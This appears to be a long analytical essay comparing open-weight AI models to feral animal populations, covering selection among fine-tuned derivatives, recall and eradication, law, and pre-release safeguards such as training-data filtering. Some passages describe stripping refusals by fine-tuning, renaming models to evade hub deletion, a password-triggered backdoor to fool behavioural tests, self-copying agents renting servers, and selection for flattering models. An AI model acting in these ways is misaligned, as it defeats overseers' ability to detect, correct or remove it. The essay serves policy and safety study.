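Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) / w̄ + E(*w* Δ*z*) / w̄

Here *z* is a trait, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, and *w* is the number of derivatives the model has. Δ*z* is the average difference in *z* between those derivatives and their parent, and a bar or an E marks an average over all the parents. The first term measures selection, and is negative if models that refuse more have fewer derivatives. The second term measures changes that occur when the derivatives are made.

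Suppose one model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and another refuses 10 percent, so the average is 50 percent. In the first case, the stricter model has one derivative and the other has three, and every derivative refuses as often as its parent. The average among the derivatives is 30 percent, and selection caused the whole fall. In the second case, each model has two derivatives. Fine-tuning cuts the refusal rate of the stricter model's derivatives to 50 percent, while the other model's derivatives still refuse 10 percent. The average again falls to 30 percent, but without selection, because both models have the same number of derivatives.

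The laboratory evidence that fine-tuning weakens refusals concerns the second term. It shows that derivatives can differ from their parents, but not that models with weaker refusals have more derivatives. The loss of refusals is therefore not proof of natural selection, just as the shrinking of the Soay sheep does not prove that smaller sheep have more lambs.

#### Variation

Open-weight models vary, and people produce most of the variation on purpose. For example, they remove a model's refusals, merge it with other models, or train it on data from other models.

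The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this kind of borrowing. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares it to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance by copying genes from other lineages, and reports the suggestion that an AI could find and add whatever code it needs to survive. Boudry and Friederich argue that mixing lineages weakens natural selection by leaving fewer separate lines of descent for it to act on. They expect open-source AI to mix especially freely. But in the 10a Labs count of models without safeguards, altered originals outnumbered merges by about six to one. Most of these models therefore still seem to have a single parent, and mixing is probably too rare to prevent selection.

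Unintended variation is a bigger problem for Boudry's argument about different tastes. Someone fine-tuning a model for a hospital and someone fine-tuning one for a phone company want different things, but both may weaken the model's refusals without noticing. Dog breeders who want different dogs do not all make their dogs more aggressive by accident. For refusals, then, having many breeders protects less than Boudry suggests. Derivatives of the same model on Hugging Face also tend to change in the same direction, at least in their descriptions, though none of this implies that the models are becoming selfish.

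#### Heredity

Models meet the heredity condition better than animals do, since a copied file is normally identical to the original. But evolution also needs a source of new variants, such as imperfect copying. Stored models don't mutate, so variation among them, like copying, currently depends on people.

#### Who does the copying, and why

People choose which models to modify, repackage and build applications on. Their reasons probably include how well a model answers, whether it fits on a laptop, whether it refuses requests, and how easy it is to install.

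Modified models are still domesticated by Boudry and Friederich's test. Every step needs a person, or a program that a person set up, to make a copy. Someone who runs an account that converts thousands of models can hardly consider each one carefully, but the models are converted because people use them. The April paper is right that nobody coordinates these choices, and "ecology" is a fair word for the result.

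It is less clear which traits the choices favour. Hendrycks counts a trait as naturally selected only if the trait itself causes some of the difference in copying. 10a Labs, for example, attributes the success of one family of models without safeguards mainly to its place in Ollama's library. If so, the family's lack of refusals spread partly because of where the models were available, much as the coats of Soay sheep may have changed because of genes next to the coat-colour gene. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, success that depends on a place in a library is less Darwinian than success that depends on the model's own features.

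Nobody seems to have measured whether removing a model's safeguards leads people to copy it more. The 10a Labs count covers only models without safeguards, so it can't show whether people copy them more than ordinary ones. A study could compare pairs of derivatives that have the same parent, size and release month but differ in how often they refuse requests. If the one that refuses less had more derivatives of its own in most pairs, that would be evidence of selection, though still selection by people.

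### Selection without a plan

Darwin described a middle case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. People favour certain animals, and the breed changes although nobody planned it. In methodical selection, by contrast, a breeder chooses parents to achieve an intended result. Boudry and Friederich recount how Darwin used unconscious selection to prepare readers for the idea of selection without a breeder. Gering and colleagues likewise attribute domestication to both deliberate choices and unintended effects.

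Much of the selection among open-weight models is probably unconscious. Suppose two derivatives are equally accurate, but one is slightly more flattering, and 55 percent of people who compare them prefer it. If people build the next round of derivatives from the model they prefer, the ratio of more flattering models to less flattering ones grows by a factor of 55/45, or about 1.22, each round. Starting from equal numbers, 88 percent of the models would be the more flattering kind after ten rounds. No one would need to intend this, and many users might say they dislike flattery if asked.

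Hendrycks similarly warns that an AI can spread by seeming useful as well as by being useful. Boudry could correctly reply that people are still choosing, but in this case we have to measure what they pick, because we can't predict the outcome by asking them what they want. So even when people choose every copy, the breeders' good intentions are not enough to reassure us about breeding.

Unconscious selection could also favour models that are hard to replace, as in Hendrycks's example of the AI that has become part of a company's operations. A programmer who has built an application around one model may keep it to avoid the work of switching. So far this effect looks weak, since many of the people who remove safeguards quickly switched to Chinese parent models. Users can also delete their own copies of a model, even if other users are attached to theirs. Unconscious selection gives more reason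 to expect models that please people than models that resist them.

### Five properties to check

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful, but argue that regulators need something to measure before they can apply it. They propose assessing whether an AI system has five properties that together could let it evolve. The assessment would cover the whole system, including the software around a model, because an agent can now change its own instructions, memory and skills while it runs, and copies could inherit those changes even if the weights stayed the same.

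The table applies their five properties to an ordinary derivative on a model hub and to a hypothetical agent whose owner lets it rent servers and start new copies of itself.

| Property | Derivative on a hub | Agent that can rent servers |
|---|---|---|
| Copies itself without a person | No | Yes, within whatever limits its owner sets |
| Passes on lasting changes | Yes, through weights and adapters | Yes, also through instructions, memory and tools |
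| Has a source of variation | Yes, people fine-tune and merge it | Yes, if it can rewrite its own instructions or tools |
| Faces selection | Yes, mainly through people's choices | Yes, possibly also through which copies can pay for their servers |
| Can act on its surroundings | Not until someone runs it with the necessary tools | Yes |

The derivative has three of the five properties without anyone having taken a special risk. People remain involved because it can't copy itself or act on its surroundings, but software connected to the model could supply both abilities. The same published weights could therefore be in a breeder scenario on one computer and close to an ecosystem scenario on another, a difference that an assessment of the file alone would miss.

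Rana and Singh would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing on their own or deploy themselves without supervision. They want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of ancestry that cover adapters, merges, instructions and memory. These records would make selection much easier to study. On Hugging Face, naming a parent is voluntary, so it is often impossible to tell how many derivatives a model has.

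### Signs that selection had left human hands

People may want a model to behave harmfully, so the popularity of a harmful model would not show that people had lost control of selection. A single model that copied itself to another computer would not show this either. If all its copies were identical, they could spread like an ordinary computer virus, but they could not evolve.

Stronger evidence would have three parts. First, new copies would have to keep appearing without any person starting or approving them. Second, the copies would have to differ and pass on their differences. Third, some of those differences would have to affect how many copies each one made. To establish this, investigators would need to follow several generations. They might find, for example, that copies which used less memory were becoming more common on servers whose owners didn't know about them.

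Cases in which people let other AI systems do the selecting will be the hardest to classify. A company might let an agent test hundreds of derivatives, keep the best and fine-tune them again, with no employee looking at the results. This selection could be outside human control even if, as Boudry and Friederich argue, a capable AI would not select blindly because it could plan ahead.

Changing the criterion would be one way to find out. If the company told its agent to prefer models that refuse harmful requests, and such models became more common over the next few rounds, the company would still be the breeder. If the models kept changing as before, something other than the company's criterion would determine which ones had successors.

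## Can a feral population be removed, or a released model recalled?

Hunters have cleared feral goats from whole islands, but clearing a continent is much harder. Bomford and O'Brien's review, *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests* (1995), found that no campaign had eradicated a well-established introduced vertebrate from any continent. A released model resembles the continental case and is in some ways harder to remove, because one surviving copy can replace all the others. People can still make a model harder to find, run and misuse, which is closer to pest control than to eradication.

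### Six conditions for eradication

Bomford and O'Brien define eradication as removing every wild population from a defined area, permanently and by a fixed date. A campaign without an end date is continuing control, whatever its organisers call it. Eradication is possible only if three conditions hold:

1. People remove animals faster than the population replaces them, however few are left.
2. No animals arrive from outside.
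3. Every animal that can breed is at risk.

Another three determine whether eradication is a better choice than continuing control:

4. People can detect the animals when only a few remain.
5. The benefits justify the cost better than continuing control would.
6. The public, landowners and the law support the campaign.

The first condition gives a simple threshold. Suppose a population of *N* animals would multiply by *L* in a year if left alone, and hunters remove a fraction *h* of it each year. After a year, *N*(1 − *h*)*L* animals are left. The population shrinks only if (1 − *h*)*L* is less than 1, which means

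*h* > 1 − 1/*L*

Bomford and O'Brien collected estimates of how fast four species multiply while people are culling them. The last column applies the formula.

| Feral animal | Increase per year | *L* | Share that hunters must exceed each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 86% | 1.86 | 46% |
| Goat | 75% | 1.75 | 43% |
| Donkey | 23% | 1.23 | 19% |
| Horse | 20% | 1.20 | 17% |

A campaign that barely exceeds the threshold can take decades. Hunters who removed 60 percent of the pigs every year would need about 31 years to reduce 10,000 pigs to one. If they removed 80 percent, they would need about nine years.

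Removal becomes harder to sustain as the animals become scarce. The survivors have more food, so they breed faster, and hunters spend more time looking for each one. Many campaigns therefore stall at a low population density and turn into continuing control that nobody planned.

### Goats on an island and on a continent

Clearing goats from New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers just over 29 square kilometres, took 12 years. The surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and the vegetation grew back, giving them cover and food. The goats also doubled their birth rate. If that raised their yearly increase from 75 to 150 percent, the share that hunters had to remove each year to keep the population from growing rose from 43 to 60 percent. The last goat took 1,000 hunter-days to find and kill, and the last five cost $10,000 each.

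The campaign succeeded because the sea kept other goats out and the hunters kept going after the damage had become negligible. Elsewhere, hunters have used "Judas" goats, which wear radio collars and lead them to the remaining herds. This method doesn't work on pigs because they are less sociable. On Kapiti Island, also in New Zealand, people combined traps, poison and trained dogs to remove possums, because no single method put every possum at risk.

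Mainland Australia is more than 250,000 times as large as Raoul Island. Bomford and O'Brien judged that its feral goats definitely fail one of their six conditions and probably fail three others, and they were unsure about the remaining two. Farm goats escape and join the feral ones, so the government would have to ban goat farming across the country's grazing lands. Recreational hunters are also believed to have released goats so they could hunt them. Some people earn a living from feral goats and would lose income if a campaign succeeded.

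Eradication has become more feasible since 1995. New Zealand's Department of Conservation notes in *Quantitative decision support for eradication* that new technology has made it possible to clear larger islands and some mainland areas. Eradication still requires removing every animal and keeping others out.

### Does imperfect control select for evasion?

Trapping alone can't remove a feral population if some animals avoid the traps. If that wariness is inherited, trapping removes the other animals and leaves the wary ones to breed. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this reasoning to AI. According to a summary by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they warn that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help to escape it. They compare this with bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics and pests that evolve resistance to pesticides.

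In 1950, scientists released the myxoma virus to control Australia's feral rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 percent of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had become common, because rabbits that survived longer gave mosquitoes more time to pick up the virus and spread it. The rabbits also became more resistant. Researchers repeatedly caught young rabbits at Lake Urana in New South Wales and infected them with virus of the same strength, and the share that died fell from about 90 to about 25 percent within seven years.

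A simplified calculation shows why such a deadly disease selects so strongly for resistance. Suppose that an epidemic kills 99 percent of ordinary rabbits but only 90 percent of a resistant type, and that offspring resemble their parents. Ten percent of the resistant rabbits and 1 percent of the others survive, so each epidemic multiplies the odds that a rabbit is resistant by ten. If 1 percent of rabbits are resistant at the start, about 9 percent are after one epidemic and about half are after two. A disease that killed 50 percent of ordinary rabbits and 45 percent of resistant ones would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

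However, severe control can also wipe out the resistant type by chance. If 1 percent of a colony of 1,000 rabbits are resistant, that is ten rabbits. If each dies with probability 0.9, all ten die with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. Among a million rabbits there would be 10,000 resistant ones, and some would almost certainly survive. This helps explain why eradication can work on an island before evasion evolves, while the same methods on a continent produce a population that is harder to kill.

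The warning therefore does not always hold. A population evolves to evade removal only if some animals inherit a way of evading it and enough of those animals survive. The goats on Raoul Island did become evasive, but mostly by learning, and hunters still killed every one.

#### When people do the evading

A modified model on a hub can't act to avoid deletion, but the person who uploaded it can, for instance by giving it a neutral name. Suppose a hub has 500 models with "uncensored" in their names and 500 similar models with neutral names, and its staff delete 90 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second. That leaves 50 models with "uncensored" in their names and 450 with neutral names, so the neutral share rises from 50 to 90 percent after one round of deletions. This is selection for evasion in Müller et al.'s sense, but the trait it favours is the model's name, and the weights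 stay the same.

Uploaders can also adapt without waiting for selection, by reading the hub's rules and renaming all 500 models before anyone deletes them. This resembles the Raoul goats' learning more than the rabbits' evolution, but it can spread beyond a single herd because uploaders can post instructions for everyone. Renaming would probably also make such models harder for researchers to count, since 10a Labs found them largely by searching for telltale words.

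If the hub tested how models behave instead of reading their names, an uploader could evade the test by training a model to refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a certain password. Every copy of the model would have the same hidden behavior. But the uploader would have to share the password with users, and the hub's staff could find it the same way the users do.

So the analogy holds for the files that remain after a purge, which will be harder to detect than the original population. It doesn't show that the models themselves would come to resist people. Uploaders are also easier to control than rabbits in one respect, because they may stop if they fear prosecution or get bored, while rabbits keep breeding despite the risk. Goat control has also faced human opposition, from hunters who put goats back.

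### Why nobody can recall a published model

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It could do this because customers had never received the weights and had only sent requests to computers that ran the models for them.

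Moonshot cannot recall Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could close its online service and delete the model's page on Hugging Face, but every downloaded copy would still work. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what the developer of a hosted model can do after release: monitor use, limit the number of requests, cut off an abusive customer, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can do none of these things to that copy.

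A licence restores little of a developer's control over a released model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, although their licence prohibited military use.

#### The arithmetic of a recall

If a recall removes each of *n* copies of a model with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the probability that it removes all of them is 0.9^*n*. For 10 copies this is 35 percent, the same figure as for the ten resistant rabbits. For 50 copies it is 0.5 percent, even though the recall would remove 45 of them on average. To have a 95 percent chance of removing all 50, the recall would need to remove each copy with a probability of 99.9 percent.

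Removals are not fully independent, which makes public copies easier to recall. If one hub stores all 50, a single decision can delete them together. Private downloads make a recall much harder. Suppose a hub has a 99 percent chance of deleting every public copy, but three people have the model on their own disks, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing or deleting it. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 × 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000. Three private copies therefore make the recall practically hopeless, and a popular model may have thousands.

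#### How released weights fare on the other conditions

Growth is a bigger obstacle for models than for any animal. If someone re-uploads the last copy of a model and 99 people download it that day, *L* is 100 per day. At that rate, a recall would have to remove more than 99 percent of the copies every day to reduce their number. A very small animal population may also die out without further hunting, because the survivors fail to find mates. A single copy of a model is enough to make more, so a recall can't rely on this effect to eliminate the last few.

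How fast a population spreads may matter even more than how fast it grows. Bomford and O'Brien cite a comparison of muskrats, which Britain got rid of, with mink, which it did not. Muskrats multiply faster but stay close to where they were born, while mink travel much further, so they kept turning up outside the area where trappers were working. A model can reach another country in the time it takes to download. As with animals, the best chance of removing one comes right at the start, perhaps within minutes of a mistaken upload.

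Immigration is another obstacle. Even if a government erased one model from every computer in the country, people could download it again from abroad, or download a different one that is about as capable, even if the two share no weights. Eradicating one model would be a bit like clearing an island of one breed of goat while other breeds remain. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, so no single government outside China can stop the supply.

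Every copy of a model can produce more copies, so a recall would have to be able to reach all of them. A court can order a hub to delete a file, but it can't order an unidentified person to wipe a disk. Copies are also harder to find than the animals on Raoul Island, where hunters could cover all the ground on foot. Tools that compare weights can show whether a file descends from a known model, but only once someone has the file.

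### What a recall would cost

Even if a recall were possible, its benefits would have to outweigh its harms, most of which would fall on people who use open models for ordinary purposes.

Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable weights out of public hands, but they list many benefits of open weights. People can run a model privately, adapt it to languages and fields that large companies neglect, audit it independently, repeat one another's research, and depend less on a handful of providers. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma cite a study of difficult cases from a Boston teaching hospital, in which Meta's open Llama 3.1 suggested possible diagnoses about as well as a leading closed model. A hospital that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. The same freedom to modify a model and run it where nobody else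 is watching also helps criminals. Nobel and colleagues describe WormGPT, which criminals built on an older open model to write malware and convincing phishing emails.

Much of the research on how safeguards fail also depends on open weights. Guo and colleagues needed the whole model to follow a refusal from layer to layer, and could not have done so by sending requests to a closed model.

The June shutdown shows another benefit of models that can't be recalled. Every business that relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5 lost access at once because of an order addressed to somebody else, whereas businesses using downloaded models would have kept theirs. The same protection extends to criminals, and any recall that could take a published model away from them could also take it away from a hospital.

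The economic benefit is hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models in particular, so they use figures for open science and open-source software. By one estimate, open science contributes €65–95 billion a year to the European Union's economy, and by another, open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to countries' GDP in the long run. These figures suggest that sharing can be very valuable, but they are of little use for judging models, because ordinary open-source software doesn't come with safeguards that somebody can train away.

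Eradication can also harm animals that aren't its target. British trappers caught seven other animals for every muskrat. These included otters, native birds and thousands of water voles. About 30 percent of what 10a Labs first collected was irrelevant, so a hub that deleted everything found by such a search would likewise delete many projects unrelated to removing safeguards.

The delay before benefits arrive weakens the case further. Bomford and O'Brien stress that eradication costs a lot at the start and brings benefits over decades, so whether it is worthwhile depends heavily on the discount rate. At 10 percent a year, a benefit that arrives in 30 years is worth about 6 percent as much as the same benefit today. The benefit of recalling a model shrinks even without discounting, because better open models soon take that model's place. If a recall took as long as the campaign on Raoul Island,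 the model would be 12 years out of date by the time the last copy was removed.

The benefits may not always outweigh the harm. In 2024, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but it recommended building the capacity to monitor them and act later. It was assessing the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's. A model that gave many people real help with making a biological weapon could do enough damage to outweigh all the benefits described in this section, and it could not be recalled either.

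### What people can still limit

When eradication is impossible, Bomford and O'Brien recommend ongoing control, which aims to limit the damage. A hub can do this by regularly deleting models without safeguards, even if it never removes them all. Suppose 338 such models are added each month, the recent rate in the 10a Labs count, and the hub's staff then delete a fixed share of all those present. If they delete 10 percent a month, the number left levels off at about 3,000. At 50 percent it levels off at 338, and at 90 percent at about 38. The number rises again whenever the deletions stop, and people who have already downloaded a model keep it.

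**Hosting and search.** Hugging Face can disable or delete repositories that break its content rules. In 2022 it blocked access to GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an internet forum notorious for abuse, but people had already downloaded it and could share it elsewhere. The site evidently doesn't delete models just because their refusals have been removed, since it hosted thousands openly labelled that way in early 2026. A hub can also leave a model out of search results and recommendations, or require users to log in and accept conditions before they download it. These milder measures would not stop a determined person, but many people choose whatever is easiest to find.

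If the few accounts that make most of the compact copies refused to convert models that lack safeguards, casual users would have fewer of those models to choose from. But someone else could take over the work, so the effect might last only weeks or months.

**Large-scale computing.** The largest models are the easiest to control. Few people can run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home, so most users would have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which can check who its customers are and close the account of one who breaks the law. But the company can't easily tell which model a customer is running without inspecting the customer's work, and hospitals and banks would have good reason to refuse that. This kind of control also doesn't work for a model that fits on a laptop. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at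 the right chokepoints.

Harmful uses of a released model can be countered without finding its weights. Fraud is illegal whichever model wrote the email, and police can pursue the fraudster. Banks can delay suspicious payments, and software companies can fix the flaws that a model might help an attacker find. These measures work equally well against closed models, stolen models and people who use no AI. They are less reassuring when a single success would be catastrophic, as with a biological weapon, because punishment would come too late.

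Barcelona's campaign against feeding pigeons is a reasonable precedent for these measures, since it reduced the number of birds without eradicating them. To find out whether its own measures worked, a hub would also need a comparison group, like Barcelona's district without a campaign. For example, it could hide a random half of the models in question from its search results and compare how often people download each half.

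### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly regulated what developers do before or at release. They have placed few duties on the people who later modify a model.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models, including open ones. Open models are exempt from some of its documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 helps developers comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users because open models are hard to monitor once released.

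Someone who modifies a model can also become a provider under the Act, with duties of their own. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Hardly any derivative comes near that. Training a model on 5,000 examples of 200 tokens each, five times over, uses 5 million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare hobbyists and small firms from paperwork, but it is based on computing power and ignores how the modification changes the model's behavior. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the people who do it fall far below the threshold.

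#### The United States

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the most advanced models responsible for certain safeguards after release. Nobel and colleagues point out that open-weight developers could not have complied, because they can't update or withdraw copies that other people hold. The bill would in effect have prohibited open-weight releases of those models. Any law that requires a working recall can only discourage publication, because it can't make a published model recallable.

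Federal policy has since favoured openness. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. The White House showed companies the details on August 4, and Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) report in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the voluntary review leaves open models out. According to Xinhua (2026), which cites American media, it covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, although the government might review open ones later if their capabilities increase sharply. The difficulty of recall would suggest the opposite policy. A developer can switch off a dangerous closed model the same day, so an early review matters most for open models, which nobody can switch off once they are released. The government may have judged that open models are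 still too weak for this to matter, or that a review would cede the open-model market to Chinese developers.

The US Constitution may limit stricter rules. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether model weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections anyway. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank, proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026). Public support, the last of Bomford and O'Brien's conditions, is therefore uncertain for models, as it was for the feral goats on San Clemente Island. When the US Navy tried to shoot the goats from helicopters, a group called Give Our Animals Time sued, and the Navy had to use only non-lethal methods, which didn't work.

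#### China

China has the most influence over the supply of new open models, and its government has sent mixed signals. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called both for openness and for AI to be secure and controllable. That month Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

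On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large models and agents. Companies had to start registering exports of these technologies the same day, before the rules were final. The proposal would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities. In answers published by ifeng (2026), a ministry spokesperson promised that companies releasing AI technology as open source would receive licences automatically, almost as soon as they applied. Within a week, an account linked to the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed their registration, according to *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). It added that the rules would ban exports of models trained on what the state classes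 as core data.

An opinion piece in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the proposal as a demonstration that Beijing could stop open-weight releases if it wanted to. So far it hasn't, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after the registration requirement took effect.

If Beijing did stop it, the supply of new models would fall sharply. That would come closer to meeting the condition of no immigration than anything another government could do, but it would not affect the models people already have. The draft explicitly exempts technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. This is probably the only workable rule, since no export control can bring back a file that people in other countries have downloaded.

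## What can be done before release?

Because nobody can recall a published model, a developer has to take most precautions before uploading the weights. People who move living things to new places have the same problem, and they take two main kinds of precaution: they build a limit into the organism so that it can't reproduce or survive on its own, or they assess a species before importing it and refuse it if it looks dangerous. Developers can take similar precautions, but a limit built into a model is less secure than sterility in a fish, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it, while nobody who catches the fish can make it fertile.

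### Fish that cannot breed

Lake and canal managers in the United States stock grass carp, an Asian fish, because it eats water weeds. If the carp bred in rivers, they could strip out plants that other animals need, so many states allow only sterile ones. Hatcheries produce these by putting fertilised eggs under high pressure for a few minutes. A treated egg keeps a set of chromosomes that it would otherwise discard, so the fish grows up with three sets instead of the usual two and is called triploid. Chromosomes have to pair up when an animal makes eggs or sperm, and three sets can't pair evenly. Almost all of a triploid's eggs or sperm therefore have the wrong number, and any offspring normally die young.

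The treatment doesn't work on every egg. If it works on 99 percent, a batch of 10,000 young carp still contains about 100 fertile ones. An inspector who tested 120 fish from that batch would find no fertile ones about 30 percent of the time (0.99^120). American growers therefore test every fish's blood for the larger nuclei found in cells with a third set of chromosomes.

Sterility limits how many descendants a triploid carp can have, but the fish still eats as much as other carp and can live for many years.

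### Bacteria that need an artificial nutrient

A factory that uses bacteria needs them to keep reproducing, so biologists contain them by making them depend on a nutrient that people supply. *Auxotrophy to Xeno-DNA*, a review of such methods, traces the idea to 1977, when Curtiss and colleagues developed a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that could make neither DAP, which it needed for its cell wall, nor thymine, which it needed for its DNA.

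Both substances also occur outside the laboratory. In *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015) grew bacteria with these two defects in a rich broth containing the remains of dead *E. coli*. The bacteria grew well without any new mutation because the broth and the remains supplied what they lacked.

Mandell and colleagues then made *E. coli* depend on bipA, an amino acid that the bacteria would not find in nature. Cells read their genes three letters at a time, and one of these triplets normally marks the end of a protein. The researchers used a strain in which that triplet was free and made it code for bipA instead. They used a computer to search 13,564 positions in 112 essential proteins for places where bipA would fit and natural amino acids would fit badly. They then rebuilt several of these proteins around bipA,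 so that without it the proteins would not fold properly and the cell could not grow.

| What the bacteria need | Cells that escaped |
|---|---|
| DAP | About 1 in 110 million within 7 days |
| DAP and thymine | About 1 in 110 million within 7 days |
| BipA, for two enzymes | None within 3 days, but some colonies by day 7 |
| BipA, for three proteins | None within 14 days, in a test that could detect 1 in 450 billion |

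*A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* gives the US National Institutes of Health guideline as fewer than one escape per 100 million cells. The bacteria that needed DAP met that guideline, but they still grew on dead bacteria. An escape rate measured in one dish can be a poor guide to what happens in soil or in a gut.

Of the bacteria built to need bipA in two enzymes, the few that escaped this need grew slowly, and ordinary *E. coli* soon crowded them out. The escaped bacteria that the researchers sequenced no longer had a working version of an enzyme that breaks down badly folded proteins, so the faulty enzymes presumably lasted long enough to do some work. The researchers blocked this escape route by making the protein that handles bipA depend on bipA too.

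Making bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient does not always contain them so well. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain that needs a different artificial amino acid to make the antidote to its own poison. The strain produced about one escape per 71,000 cell divisions.

In *Synthetic auxotrophy remains stable after continuous evolution*, Kunjapur, Napolitano and colleagues tested the bipA strain for much longer, growing it for 100 days while gradually reducing the supply of bipA. The shrinking supply gave any escaping mutant a growing advantage, but none escaped. The bacteria did evolve to grow normally on a tenth as much bipA, partly through changes to three genes for moving substances in and out of the cell. The safeguard works only while nobody supplies the nutrient. When the researchers supplied bipA to a related strain in a dish of human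 cells, the bacteria overran the dish.

*A Metagenome-Based Methodology to Track Genomically Recoded Strains* reports that the strain also competed poorly in laboratory conditions resembling fresh water. It notes that researchers still know little about how well such containment works in real environments.

### Screening plants before import

Australia has used a scoring system for new plants since 1997. Officials answer up to 49 questions about a plant's history, preferred climate and biology, and most answers add or subtract a few points. For example, a plant gains points if it is a weed elsewhere or if its seeds travel on the wind. It loses three points if it is highly domesticated, but can regain some if it has run wild where people grow it or has weedy forms, as rice does. Officials accept plants that score below 1, reject those that score above 6, and investigate those in between.

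The system's designers tested it on 370 plants whose behaviour they already knew. It either rejected each serious weed or marked it for further study, and it rejected 7 percent of the harmless plants. In later tests in other regions, including Hawaii and Florida, it rejected about 90 percent of major invaders on average and accepted about 70 percent of harmless plants.

If serious weeds are rare, most of the plants that even a good test rejects will be harmless. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed plants would become serious weeds, and the test rejects 90 percent of those and 7 percent of the rest. It then rejects 18 weeds and about 69 harmless plants. The test is worthwhile if keeping out one serious weed is worth more than losing about four harmless plants, which seems likely for a weed that could overrun pasture across a continent. A similar screen for AI models would probably also block many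 useful ones, and its value would depend on how much harm the few dangerous ones would do.

How a plant has behaved elsewhere is among the best clues to how it will behave after import, but a new model has no such record. Outsiders may also retrain a model on the day of its release, whereas a plant's biology stays much the same in the months after import. Anyone screening a model therefore has to consider how others could change it.

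### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model's training

A developer can try to keep a model ignorant of a dangerous subject by removing text about that subject from the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a model stays ignorant when someone later tries to teach it the subject.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text. For the others, a program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which an AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents about potentially dangerous biology. The researchers removed every document that contained at least two of these words, about 8 percent of the documents in the main training set. For the last stage of training, they also tried a milder filter, in which a small AI classifier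 checked the flagged documents and kept those it rated harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

The researchers measured the result with a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right, compared with 25 percent for random guessing among the four options. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

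The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject, which took about 10,000 updates and 17 hours on two processors. The models still scored low. They withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

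#### Why missing knowledge lasts longer than a refusal

Guo and colleagues removed most of Llama's refusals with 25 updates on harmless data. Refusing is a tendency, which a few examples can shift when the model already has the knowledge to answer differently. Missing knowledge consists of thousands of separate facts, too many for a hundred examples to supply. To restore it, someone has to find the right text and train the model on a lot of it.

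This would also explain why filtering doesn't work for every kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues found that models other researchers had trained without toxic and otherwise harmful text did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so it can learn these behaviors from very little text.

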